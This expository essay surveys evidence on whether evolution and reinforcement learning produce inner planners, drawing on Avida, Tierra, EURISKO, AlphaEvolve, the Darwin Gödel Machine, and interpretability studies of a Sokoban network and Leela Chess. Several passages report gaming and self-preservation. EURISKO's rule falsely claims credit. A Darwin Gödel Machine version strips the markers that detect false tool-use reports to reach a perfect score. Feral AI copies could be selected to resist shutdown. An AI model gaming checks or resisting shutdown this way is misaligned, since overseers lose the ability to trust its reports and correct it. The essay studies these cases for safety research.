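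Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems began to copy themselves without human supervision and competed for computing time and money, they would have gone feral, like a domestic animal that escapes and chooses its own mates. People would no longer control which systems were copied, and selection could favour those that resist being switched off, whatever their makers had trained them to do. Even then, evolution would not necessarily be blind, since a system that understood its own design might choose the traits of its successors.

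## Experiments with evolving programs and simulated creatures

Computer experiments let researchers start the same population fifty times, change one condition and read the code of whatever survives, whereas nobody can rerun the history of life to find out how often it produces learners or planners. But researchers also build the simulated world and its first inhabitants, so the results depend heavily on what they put in at the start.

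### Learning that speeds up evolution

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, imagined an organism whose brain has 20 possible connections and is useless unless all of them are right. Each connection is either present or absent, which makes 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible brains. Evolution usually works by keeping small improvements, but here a brain with 19 correct connections is worth no more than a brain with none. A blind search therefore has to guess the whole brain at once, and each guess has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

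Each organism had 20 genes, one per connection. A gene could make its connection present, make it absent or leave it undecided. The population had 1,000 members, as *How to Shift Bias* describes. Each organism spent its life trying random settings for its undecided connections, up to 1,000 times, and stopped if it found the right brain. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, give the fitness formula, which determined how often an organism mated:

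w = 1 + 19 × (1000 − g) / 1000

Here g is the number of trials the organism needed. An organism born with the right brain has a fitness of 20, and one that never finds it has a fitness of 1. The formula gives these averages for organisms with no wrong genes:

| Undecided connections | Chance of finding the right brain in 1,000 trials | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| 15 | 3% | 1.3 |
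| 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 5 | almost certain | 19.4 |
| 0 | born with it | 20 |

Without learning, only the bottom row would differ from 1. With learning, each additional correct gene shortens the search and so raises fitness. Organisms do not pass on what they have learned, but those with more correct genes learn sooner and have more offspring. This is a simple case of the Baldwin effect, which James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896.

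After 50 generations, the average fitness was about 11.6. *How to Shift Bias* gives an expected fitness of about 1 without learning. The population had produced only 50,000 organisms by then, but they could make up to a million guesses in *each* generation, so most of the search happened during organisms' lifetimes rather than through new births. Hinton and Nowlan argued that a guess made during a lifetime takes far fewer resources than producing a new organism and can be almost as useful to evolution.

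They also reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem, and argued that mating would break up a correct set of genes faster than it could spread. Santos and colleagues showed that this argument is wrong. An organism with the right brain passes on the full set in about one mating in 19, and its high fitness gives it 20 matings, so on average it leaves slightly more than one correct descendant. In their simulations, populations of 1,000 that could not learn still evolved the right brain in 14 of 100 runs. Learning is therefore a large help on this problem without being indispensable. (Santos and colleagues also calculate that an infinite population that reproduces without mating needs only about 15 generations. That says little about search, because an infinite population contains the right brain from the start.)

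More learning does not always help evolution. Keesing and Stork (1990), in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, evolved networks to recognise patterns and found that the genes improved fastest with an intermediate amount of learning. If learning can make up for almost any genes, good genes give little selective advantage. Hinton and Nowlan saw a mild form of this. Wrong genes disappeared from their population, but many undecided ones stayed because an organism could learn the last few connections in a handful of trials.

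The experiment shows that a fast search inside organisms can help a slow search over genes, which is one reason an outer optimiser might keep an inner one. It does not show that evolution can build an inner search, because Hinton and Nowlan wrote the learning procedure themselves. They also gave every organism the ability to recognise the right brain, and acknowledged that this ability has to exist before the effect can begin. Because the right answer never changed, selection later replaced much of the learning with inherited settings.

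### Digital organisms that react, remember and learn

Avida is a program whose organisms are short programs that copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for limited space. Researchers reward a behaviour by making the organisms that show it run faster, so that they reproduce sooner. The first organism can only copy itself. Researchers supply basic instructions, such as those for sensing, turning and comparing numbers, and any useful combination of them has to evolve.

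An organism can respond flexibly to its surroundings without choosing anything. Clune, Ofria and Pennock (2007) saw two kinds of flexibility evolve in Avida. Some organisms ran the same sequence of actions everywhere, but the results depended on their surroundings. Others chose their actions according to their surroundings. Which kind evolved depended on the challenges in the environment.

Lalejini and Ofria, in *The Evolutionary Origins of Phenotypic Plasticity*, used a world that alternated between two states. One state rewarded organisms for performing a logical operation called NAND and punished them for performing another called NOT, while the other state did the reverse. A special instruction let an organism check which operation was currently paying. They ran each condition 50 times and examined the commonest organism at the end:

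| Condition | Runs ending with some flexibility | Runs ending with perfect flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| World switches every 100 time units | 31 | 17 |
| World switches every 50 | 36 | 18 |
| World switches every 200 | 16 | 10 |
| Every 100, fewer mutations | 38 | 30 |
| Every 100, more mutations | 25 | 11 |
| Both operations always rewarded | 0 | 0 |

The effect of the mutation rate was only borderline statistically significant. Among the changing worlds, flexibility evolved least often where the change was slowest. In many of those runs, the lineage seemed to switch between always doing NAND and always doing NOT, roughly when the world changed. Lalejini and Ofria suspect that these organisms had evolved to a point where a small mutation could turn one type into the other. If they are right, the outer optimiser could adapt the lineage quickly enough that organisms able to sense the change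 had less of an advantage.

That task requires only sensing the present. *The Evolutionary Origins of Memory Use in Navigation* (Grabowski, 2009) describes tasks that also required remembering the past. On one set of paths, the first turn was marked "left" or "right" and every later marker meant only "same as last time". Some organisms evolved to store the direction and use it for the rest of their lives. On other paths, the direction could change at unpredictable points, and some organisms evolved to update the stored direction. Across such experiments, memory evolved only when it gave a significant advantage, and organisms often did surprisingly well without it.

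Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013), in *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior*, evolved 50 populations of organisms on paths that turned only left or only right. An organism could detect the end of a path only by stepping off it, which carried a small penalty. In one population, an organism appeared to anticipate the end of right-turn paths, turning round just before it and avoiding the penalty. It was counting its steps and turning round at a stored distance that suited the paths its ancestors had evolved on. When the experimenters lengthened a right-turn path, it turned round too early. On an unfamiliar left-turn path, it took the first turn in the wrong direction and failed to reproduce.

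*The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning* (Pontes, Mobley and colleagues, 2020) came closer to producing a learned learner. Its organisms followed trails of food on which one number marked left turns and another marked right turns. The software picked both numbers at random for each organism, so no organism could inherit their meaning, but the numbers stayed the same along the trail. These are the usual conditions for learning to evolve.

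Those conditions were not enough. In 50 populations whose trails began with unpredictable turns, no organism got past the first turn. In 150 populations whose trails began with a pattern that evolution could exploit, 54 produced organisms that could finish a trail. Only 11 of those 54 did so by learning. Another 42 used a reflex that Pontes and colleagues call error recovery, in which the organism turns in a default direction and, if that leads off the trail, steps back and turns the other way. The remaining population used a mixture of reflexes. Learning scored about 98% of the maximum, but a lineage with the reflex was already doing well at about 80%.

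Learning rarely evolved, even though the computation is simple. Pontes and colleagues attribute this to the success of strategies like error recovery, over which learning had no strong advantage. Learning also evolved from these reflexes. An organism that could already tell the markers apart and step back after a mistake needed to do little more than remember which marker led to the mistake. The experiment is good evidence for Hubinger and colleagues' worry about reachability, because the same task produced either learners or nothing at all, depending on whether the start of the trail rewarded the intermediate steps.

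In a second experiment, the two markers swapped meanings near the end of the trail. Organisms evolved some ability to relearn in only 18 of 900 populations. In ten of these, they could relearn however often the experimenters swapped the markers. Their ancestors had never met more than one swap in a lifetime, so this ability was somewhat broader than the one selected for. These organisms still do not pass the working test for an agent-like part, because they do not compare courses of action before acting. They learn which turn goes with which marker, but they find out where a turn leads by taking it.

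### Parasites and a rule that took the credit

Evolving programs can also exploit the system that runs them. In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a computer world populated by self-copying programs. Ray (1995) explains in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that the approach starts with handmade organisms that can already replicate and aims for something like the Cambrian explosion, when animal life rapidly diversified. The ancestral program was 80 instructions long. It found its own procedures by searching memory for short patterns that marked their starts, and the search could reach into a neighbour's memory.

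Ray's page on *parasites* describes how one mutation can produce them. Changing one bit in instruction 42 turns the pattern that marks the copying procedure into the pattern that marks the end of the creature. The creature measures itself as 45 instructions long and produces a daughter of that length, which lacks the copying procedure. When the daughter searches for one, it finds a neighbour's and runs that. Because it is short, it copies quickly, and it can spread as long as hosts are nearby.

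Hosts then evolved immunity, and parasites evolved ways round it. Ray's page on *hyper-parasites* describes creatures that exploit parasites in turn. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying procedure, the procedure jumps into the hyper-parasite's own reproduction loop instead of returning control to the parasite. The loop overwrites the parasite's record of its location and length, and from then on the parasite's processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite. Later, creatures evolved that could reproduce only in cooperating groups, as did cheats that invaded those groups.

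None of this behaviour passes the working test, although it looks like strategy. The 45-instruction parasite contains no code for exploiting other programs. It is the ancestor without the copying procedure, and it still runs the search that the ancestor used to find its own copying procedure. The parasite only replicates, and natural selection accounts for the apparent strategy.

Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO, built around 1980, made discoveries by applying rules called heuristics, some of which created or changed other heuristics. It gave each heuristic a numerical worth, which rose when the heuristic contributed to something valuable. Lenat reported in 1983 that one newly created rule quickly reached almost the highest worth possible, without needing to replicate. He found that whenever EURISKO made a valuable discovery, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. Such tricks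 were hard to prevent because the rules could change the program's code, including any safeguards, so Lenat eventually made a small part of the code impossible for them to change.

A person who did this would be seeking credit, but the rule had only a condition and an action, with no prediction that the action would raise its worth. If Lenat had changed the scoring so that false credit lowered a rule's worth, the rule would have kept acting the same way, whereas a planner with an accurate model of the scoring would have stopped.

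Parts that live off their host system can therefore arise easily and without any planning. In Tierra, changing one bit was enough. A part that exploits its host is thus poor evidence that the system contains an agent. But engineers who looked only for planners would have missed both the parasites and Lenat's rule.

### A world without a reward signal

Researchers at Harvard's Kempner Institute removed the explicit score. The institute's article *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) shows one of their worlds, a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells with 10,000 agents. In the underlying study, *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) reached populations of more than 60,000.

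Each of these "agents" has its own small neural network, which starts with random weights. An agent needs water and energy to stay alive and a third resource, biomass, to reproduce. Its child gets a copy of its network with small random changes to the weights. Nobody rewards an agent for eating or staying alive, and no agent learns during its life. Selection still favours agents that gather more, because they leave more copies. The researchers supplied the sensors and a set of ready-made actions, including eating, attacking and reproducing.

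In the "Beach" world, water lies on one side and dry land on the other. Agents in the water multiply at first. Some then wander ashore, fail to find their way back and die, leaving their biomass on the land. In a typical run without a compass, this drained the water of biomass until the whole population starved. When agents could sense which way they were facing, some evolved to travel inland, eat the biomass and return to the water. Bejjani and colleagues call this mining. They ran each condition four times:

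| Width of the world in cells | With compass: runs with mining | With compass: extinctions | Without compass: runs with mining | Without compass: extinctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 512 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Bejjani and colleagues tested whether larger worlds do better only because they contain more agents, and so more chances for a lucky mutation. They compared 4 large worlds with 16 medium and 64 small ones, with the same total area and total number of starting agents for each size. Mining evolved in all the large worlds and in 15 of the 16 medium ones, but was unreliable in the small ones. The researchers suggest that a successful mutant takes longer to spread across a large world, which leaves more variety for evolution to act on. Aaron Walsman, who led the research, told John that a large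 population is also less likely to die out from an early accident.

In an ocean world 512 cells wide, agents that could see the cells around them moved less, ate more and sustained a population more than twice as large as blind agents did. They attacked less often, but made about three kills for every four attacks. Agents that could see only a three-by-three block of cells did barely better than blind ones.

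John calls these behaviours intelligent, though a simple rule could produce even the round trips inland, which look planned. The networks have no memory, so an agent cannot remember setting out, but it can sense its direction and how much water it is carrying. A rule such as "walk inland while you have plenty of water, then face the sea and walk" would be enough. Results from other landscapes also suggest that the agents follow simple rules. With a compass, mining evolved in all four runs on an island and on an isthmus, but in only two of four around a lake and three of four along a channel. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that this is because walking straight east or west always leads back to water on an island or an isthmus, while no rule that easy works for a lake or a channel. Agents that worked out routes would depend less on whether one compass direction was safe.

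This shows that evolution can produce long and effective sequences of actions from heuristics alone. It is weak evidence against planners in general, because Bejjani and colleagues left out memory to keep the computation simple.

### Heavy search that yields ordinary code

Engineers also use evolution-like methods to write software. *AutoML-Zero* (2020), by Esteban Real and colleagues at Google, evolved machine-learning programs out of basic mathematical operations. Each program started with three empty parts, one to set things up, one to make predictions and one to learn from examples. Good programs might be as rare as one in a trillion, but the search found programs that trained small neural networks by gradient descent.

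In a sense, then, evolution built an inner optimiser. But Real and colleagues had reserved part of each program for learning, fed it examples and scored the predictions that followed. The search produced a compact procedure for sorting images into two classes. It adjusts numbers to reduce an error, and it does not calculate the effects of its predictions.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to programs. An automatic test scores each new version, and the better ones become the starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a fixed procedure for multiplying two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, where the best known method had needed 49. It also found a short, human-readable formula for assigning jobs to computers that recovers, on average, about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. ShinkaEvolve,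 a successor that Sakana AI released later in 2025, runs a similar loop with far fewer trials.

For some mathematical problems, DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that search for good constructions. Such a program might look for a better arrangement of shapes, score it by a measure that people supplied, and return it. Heavy search can therefore produce another search program without producing anything that acts in the world.

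The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, uses an evolution-like process to improve a coding agent, which is a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. The agent rewrites its own code, and the system tests the new versions on programming tasks and keeps an archive from which later versions branch. The agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The changes included better editing tools and a way to compare several attempted solutions. The language model stayed the same and could already plan before the first round, so the result is not evidence that evolution creates planners. AlphaGo's search is not evidence of this either, because people wrote it by hand.

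One of its runs resembled the EURISKO case. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop the agent from falsely reporting that it had used its tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect false reports. For EURISKO, reading the rule settled whether planning was involved. The cheating alone does not settle that here, because a language model wrote the code and may well have been able to predict the effect of the change.

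The experiments that produced flexible organisms differ from those that produced ordinary code in how much the task leaves open until the evolved program runs, not in the amount of search. AutoML-Zero searched a vast space and found a learning procedure for one kind of task, while populations of 3,600 small programs in Avida sometimes evolved organisms that could learn and relearn. An Avida organism meets markers whose meaning nobody could have stored in advance, and its own moves determine what it senses next. The outer search settles every step of the matrix method before anyone uses it. AutoML-Zero's learning procedure and AlphaEvolve's search programs fall in between, because each still has something to work out at run time, by learning or searching.

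## Planning found inside networks trained by reinforcement learning

Researchers can read an evolved Avida organism one instruction at a time, but reading a trained network's weights in order explains almost nothing, so they need other methods to find out whether a network plans. Several groups have used such methods on game-playing networks. Their results are the most direct evidence that training can produce a planner, because in the best-studied case researchers located a plan inside the network, altered it, and saw the network carry out the altered plan.

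### A game without an undo button

In Sokoban, a player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. AI researchers mostly use levels with four boxes, four targets and an eight-by-eight playing area.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks on up to 900,000 of these levels with a more refined algorithm related to REINFORCE. A network earned 10 points for completing a level and 1 point for each box moved onto a target. It lost 1 point for each box moved off a target and 0.01 points per step. The researchers did not give it the rules, a simulator or a planning procedure, so the training counts as model-free.

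Their most successful design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has a memory laid out like the board. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square and updates them mainly from the numbers for that square and its eight neighbours. The three layers run three times before each move, and the memory carries over to the next move. This layout suits finding routes across a grid, but it doesn't specify how to find them.

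After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of levels it had never seen. A ResNet, a deep image-processing network without memory, solved 96%, and a network with memory but no grid layout solved 74%. Two networks that copied the structure of known planning algorithms solved 57% and 56%.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, reasoning that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data, and do better with more time to compute. When they made the DRC stand still for up to ten steps at the start of medium-difficulty levels, it solved about 5% more of them. The network without a grid layout gained nothing from the extra steps. On levels with seven boxes instead of four, the DRC's performance dropped by only 3.5%.

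Variety in the training levels mattered here too, as Hubinger and colleagues' toy model would suggest. Networks trained on 1,000 levels instead of 900,000 solved a smaller share even of the levels they were trained on. Guez and colleagues suspect that a large set of levels leads training gradually from easy levels to hard ones. If so, variety makes planning easier to learn, as well as more useful once learned.

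None of this rules out the possibility that the network uses a large collection of heuristics instead of planning. Extra steps, for instance, might help simply because most information moves one square per update and needs time to cross the board. Researchers had to examine the network's internals to settle the question.

### Reading a plan out of the network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own DRC for 250 million steps. To count as planning, the network had to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and use them to help choose its actions. These three conditions nearly match the working test for an agent-like part.

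Bush and colleagues began by training probes, which are small separate classifiers that predict some fact from a network's internal numbers. For each square, one kind of probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the next box on that square would be pushed off. Each kind chose among five answers (four directions and "never"), so a probe that read one layer's 32 numbers for one square needed only 160 weights, far too few to solve a Sokoban level. The probes still did much better than similar probes that read the visible board, so most of the computation behind their predictions must have happened inside the network.

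When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew gradually, several at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met. In some levels the network first laid out a direct route that could not work, then replaced it with a longer one or switched a box to a different target. When the researchers held the player still for five steps, the decoded plan predicted what the player later did increasingly well. Plans also adapted when walls appeared or vanished mid-level.

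A network can contain information that doesn't affect its behaviour, so a successful probe shows only that a plan is present. It takes a further experiment to show that the network uses the plan.

### Changing the plan

The experiment is an intervention, meaning that researchers change some of a network's internal numbers while it runs and observe the effect. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels where the player could walk to the boxes by a short or long route, and another 200 where a box could travel to its target by a short or long route. Without intervention, the network took the short route. The researchers then added the numerical pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated everything with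 random patterns of similar size.

| Layer altered | Player's route, learned pattern | Player's route, random pattern | Box's route, learned pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often, so part of the effect may come from merely disturbing the short route, though their success varied widely from one pattern to the next. The learned patterns did far better in nearly every case. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, they edited only a few squares, and the network changed the rest of its plan to fit.

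Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, reached similar conclusions at about the same time with another DRC. The two studies share an author and part of their probe design, but Taufeeque and colleagues tested their network on ordinary hard levels instead of specially built ones. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Editing a box's planned direction changed the player's action to match in 49.3% of cases.

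Many of the failures behind that modest figure seem to have occurred when the edited push would have jammed a box against a wall. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. When they stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. A network that executed whatever its memory contained would have jammed the boxes, so these failures are some of the better evidence that this network checks its plans in some way.

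The same study explains why standing still helps the network. Having it stand still for six extra steps at the start raised the solve rate by 4.7%, and the decoded plan grew longer and more accurate during those steps. Without them, the network tended to push the first box about four steps too early on levels where placing that box can block the rest.

The network also gains extra planning time on its own by sometimes walking in a small circle before an irreversible push, which Taufeeque and colleagues call pacing. Its plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times. When the researchers trained another network with a lower penalty for standing still than for walking, it spent more of its pacing steps standing still, but the total number of these steps stayed the same. The network may pace simply because it holds back a push until one plan clearly dominates, so pacing doesn't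 show that it can detect when it needs more computation.

Bush and colleagues also examined copies of their network saved every million steps during early training. The network reliably benefited from extra time only once its internal plans were clear enough for the probes to read. This timing is weaker evidence than an intervention, but it is what one would expect if the plans were the reason extra time helps.

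### How the network extends and drops a path

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied how the network from the 2024 study makes a plan. The network's three layers hold 96 numbers per square, and a channel is one of these numbers taken across the whole board. In 59 of the channels, called path channels, high values mark where a box or the player will later move. Most of the clearest ones represent a single direction. For example, a high value on a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead, so the network can plan one push on a square now and a different push on the same square later.

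To test whether these channels matter, the researchers used ablation, which means removing part of a network and measuring the effect. They erased what a set of channels had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute whatever it could from the current board.

| Channels whose stored state the researchers erased | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels, chosen at random | 41.3% |
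| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The middle row controls for the number of channels erased, since erasing 59 would probably do more damage than erasing 37, whatever they contained. When equal numbers were erased, erasing path channels still did about four times as much damage as erasing other channels.

The network extends a plan through what the researchers call plan-extension kernels, small grids of weights that determine how the values on one square affect its neighbours. If a "box right" channel has a high value on one square, a kernel raises the value on the next square to the right, where the box would land. Another kernel works backward from the target. The kernels that start a turn are weaker, so the network tends to continue a plan in a straight line. Together, the kernels encode part of the rules of Sokoban, which nobody had given the network. Richens and colleagues' theorem gives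 reason to expect such a world model in a competent agent, but it does not predict this form.

Two further mechanisms remove bad paths. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the same kernels spread back along a path, erasing it. When two directions compete on one square, the stronger suppresses the weaker (winner-takes-all). In a level the researchers built with two equally good routes, both appeared at first, but one suppressed the other within two steps. When they deleted the weights connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active.

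The winner-takes-all pattern formed within the first 19 million of 2 billion training steps. This is relevant to the worry that training might not reach a search algorithm because half of one may be useless. Here, a partial planner was probably useful, because a kernel that extends a path by one square already helps when a box is close to its target. Stronger kernels help when the box is further away, so training could have improved the planner gradually.

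### One level by hand

The level below is small enough to work through on paper. Everything outside the table is wall.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | wall | floor | floor | wall | wall |
| **2** | player | box | floor | floor | wall |
| **3 to 6** | wall | wall | floor | wall | wall |
| **7** | wall | wall | target | wall | wall |

The solution is to push the box right once, to C2, then walk round through B1 to C1 and push the box down five times. Pushing it right twice traps it permanently in D2.

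A simplified version of the network's method needs only a few rules. An arrow on a square shows which way a box there would go. In every round, each arrow spreads one square, with strength 1 if it continues straight and 0.4 if it turns. An arrow that points into a wall gets −1, and in the next round that −1 is added to the arrow behind it. The strongest arrow on a square is the current plan. (These strengths are invented, and the real network spreads the work over many channels and lets the winner suppress its rivals.)

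| Round | From the box | From the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right at B2 | Down at C6 |
| 1 | At C2, right (1) beats down (0.4) | Down at C5 |
| 2 | Right at D2 hits the wall and gets −1; down spreads from C2 to C3 | Down at C4 |
| 3 | The −1 reaches C2, where right falls to 0 and down (0.4) wins | Down at C3 |

After round 1, the plan is the fatal one. By round 2, the two chains meet between C3 and C4, but the plan at C2 still points the wrong way. In round 3 it switches, and the arrows lead from the box to the target. An upward arrow at C2 fails in the same way as the rightward one, because it runs into the wall above C1. In the real network, other channels compute the path the player must walk to make the pushes, including the detour through B1.

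Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account of backtracking on a larger level with a similar dead end. When they forced the negative values near the wall to be positive, the network kept the bad path and tried to connect its plan straight through the wall. Across 512 ordinary levels, the same change preserved a neighbouring piece of the plan in 85.1% of cases in the long-range channels but only 48.9% in the short-range ones, where negative values also serve other purposes.

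### What makes a plan win

The most debatable part of the case is whether the DRC evaluates its plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a place where the network compared the values of several plans and found none. How much the network benefited from extra time on a level also didn't correlate with how much work A*, a standard search algorithm, needed to solve it. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search by generating several plans, predicting how each turns out and selecting the best.

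The 2025 study changes that picture somewhat, because it found that rival routes briefly exist side by side and the one with higher values wins. Those values rise along paths that connect to a target and fall along paths that meet a wall. This evaluation is crude and compares pieces of routes instead of finished plans, but it depends on where a push would lead, which is enough for an agent-like part by the working test. Most of the channels take part in the planning, so there is no separate planning component that engineers could cut out.

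Taufeeque and colleagues present the DRC as an example of the inner optimisers that Hubinger and colleagues had predicted. They also found that its objective differs from the training objective. Training in their version took away 0.1 points for every step, which favoured shorter routes, but the network's path channels don't measure length. The network takes the short route in ordinary levels because a short path connects first.

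The researchers exposed the difference by writing two unfinished routes into the network's starting memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The network chose the longer route when each was missing two squares, but the shorter one when the long route was missing three and the short route two. As in the example of the delivery vans, the two objectives lead to the same behaviour until a case separates them. Here the network wastes only a few steps, but nobody would have found the difference from scores on normal levels.

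### Larger boards

The DRC plays Sokoban well but can do nothing else, and its planning is tuned to the board size it trained on, ten by ten including the outer walls. On much larger boards, its plans fade after 10 to 15 squares because the values weaken as they spread. To run the network on such boards, the researchers had to replace its final stage, which accepts only one board size, with a small probe that reads off the next move.

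They then tested the network on zigzag corridors of different sizes. It solved them up to 15 by 15 squares and failed beyond that. Multiplying the weights that maintain and update the plan by 1.2 raised the limit to 25 by 25. The same change also fixed the network's failures on the level with the dead end, which it had solved at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30 or 40 by 40. A factor of 1.4 was too much in at least one large level, where the plan became stuck in a loop and other values changed chaotically.

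So training had produced a method that works for any arrangement of boxes and walls, but is only as strong as the training boards required. This is what one would expect from a process that selects by results, because a plan that can extend 40 squares earns little extra reward on a ten-by-ten board.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that, like AlphaZero, combines a neural network with a tree search written by engineers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines only the network, which proposes moves. The network processes the current position once, through 15 layers, with a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares. Even without the search, it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

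The study used 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version does not. In each, the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player makes a follow-up move. If the network looks ahead, information about the follow-up should influence its choice of the first move.

The main test was activation patching. The researchers ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version with a different best move. They then copied the numbers for one square, at one layer, from the altered run into the original. This made little difference for most squares, but for the square where the follow-up move would land, the average effect was equivalent to cutting the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%.

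They also found a route the information takes. Networks of this type pass information between squares through numerical links called attention weights, and Leela has about 1.5 million of them for each position. One link often runs from the landing square of the follow-up to the landing square of the first move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this link to zero was enough to cut a 50% probability of choosing the correct move to 18% or lower. A probe also predicted the follow-up move correctly 92% of the time. A similar probe on an untrained copy of the network was right 15% of the time on the harder half of that task, predicting where the piece would land.

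Jenner and colleagues tested whether the network looks ahead along one line of play, but not whether it compares several. Cruz (2025) tested this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles that offer alternative lines. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other, as one would expect if it had considered both. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves in a sequence, counting both players' moves, although the seventh seemed close to the limit. The results varied considerably with the type of puzzle. One part of the network was crucial when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved but mattered much less elsewhere, so it is doubtful that Leela uses one general look-ahead procedure for every position.

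Leela is a weaker example of spontaneous planning than the DRC because it learned to imitate a search that people wrote. During self-play, a tree search explores a position, and the network learns to predict the share of visits that the search gave to each move. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from records of searches by an earlier model. Its training therefore rewarded it for predicting the result of a look-ahead search in a single pass. It isn't surprising that some look-ahead developed inside the network, even though nobody wrote it in.

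The chess network's fifteen layers were enough for it to look several moves ahead, at least along the few lines that matter in a puzzle. This is some evidence against the objection that a network with a fixed number of steps has too little room for search.

### Correct moves that the network discards

A network can also find the right move and then play another one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, including some where the winning move was an immediate checkmate, that move ranked first in a middle layer but no longer did by the final layer.

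Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles to check whether look-ahead had failed and a middle layer had found the answer by chance. The look-ahead seemed to be working. The follow-up move still affected the output, and a probe could identify it up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% for puzzles the network solved. In 97% of cases, a separate output that estimates the chance of winning was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the chosen one.

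About 87% of the puzzles where the network discarded the winning move involve a sacrifice, and the network mostly replaced that move with a quiet, safe one. Late layers generally give more weight to safety than earlier ones do. When the researchers steered the network at layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that the original had failed, but failed 129 that the original had solved.

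The training target does not explain the forgotten puzzles either. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the original search on them, the correct move received 93.1% of the search's visits on average. Safe play is probably a good rule in most of the games the network learned from, and the network also applies it in the rare positions where safe play is wrong.

This complicates the working test, which requires a part to *act* on its evaluation. In many of these puzzles, Leela's look-ahead influences the output, but a cruder preference has a stronger effect on the choice of move. Engineers who find a planner in a network therefore can't assume that it determines what the network does, nor can they infer from a bad move that no planner exists. The steering experiment also shows that a fairly small change could give control to a planner that other parts normally override.

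### Other networks and other games

The DRC has no built-in planner, but its structure makes one easy to develop during training. A plan can spread across its grid memory the way a box moves across the board, and repeated passes give the plan time to spread. The network without a grid layout did much worse and gained nothing from extra time, so a network with a memory won't necessarily learn to plan from the same rewards.

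Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in another design, a ResNet that plays Sokoban, and in a DRC that plays a simple version of Pac-Man. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that a ResNet forms a plan that affects its behaviour, but most of their other findings about the DRC did not hold for the ResNet. The 2025 study reports the detailed mechanism, path channels and plan-extension kernels, in four further DRCs trained from different random starting points. The first result is therefore unlikely to be a fluke, but all five networks have the same design and play the same game. Bush and colleagues say nobody has yet established whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

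The choice of games also made planning more likely to be found. Researchers chose Sokoban because it is a standard test of planning, and Jenner and colleagues filtered their chess puzzles for ones that probably require look-ahead. These choices are sensible for testing whether training can produce planning, but they don't show how often it does so in ordinary jobs, where in many cases mistakes do little harm and a good guess works well.

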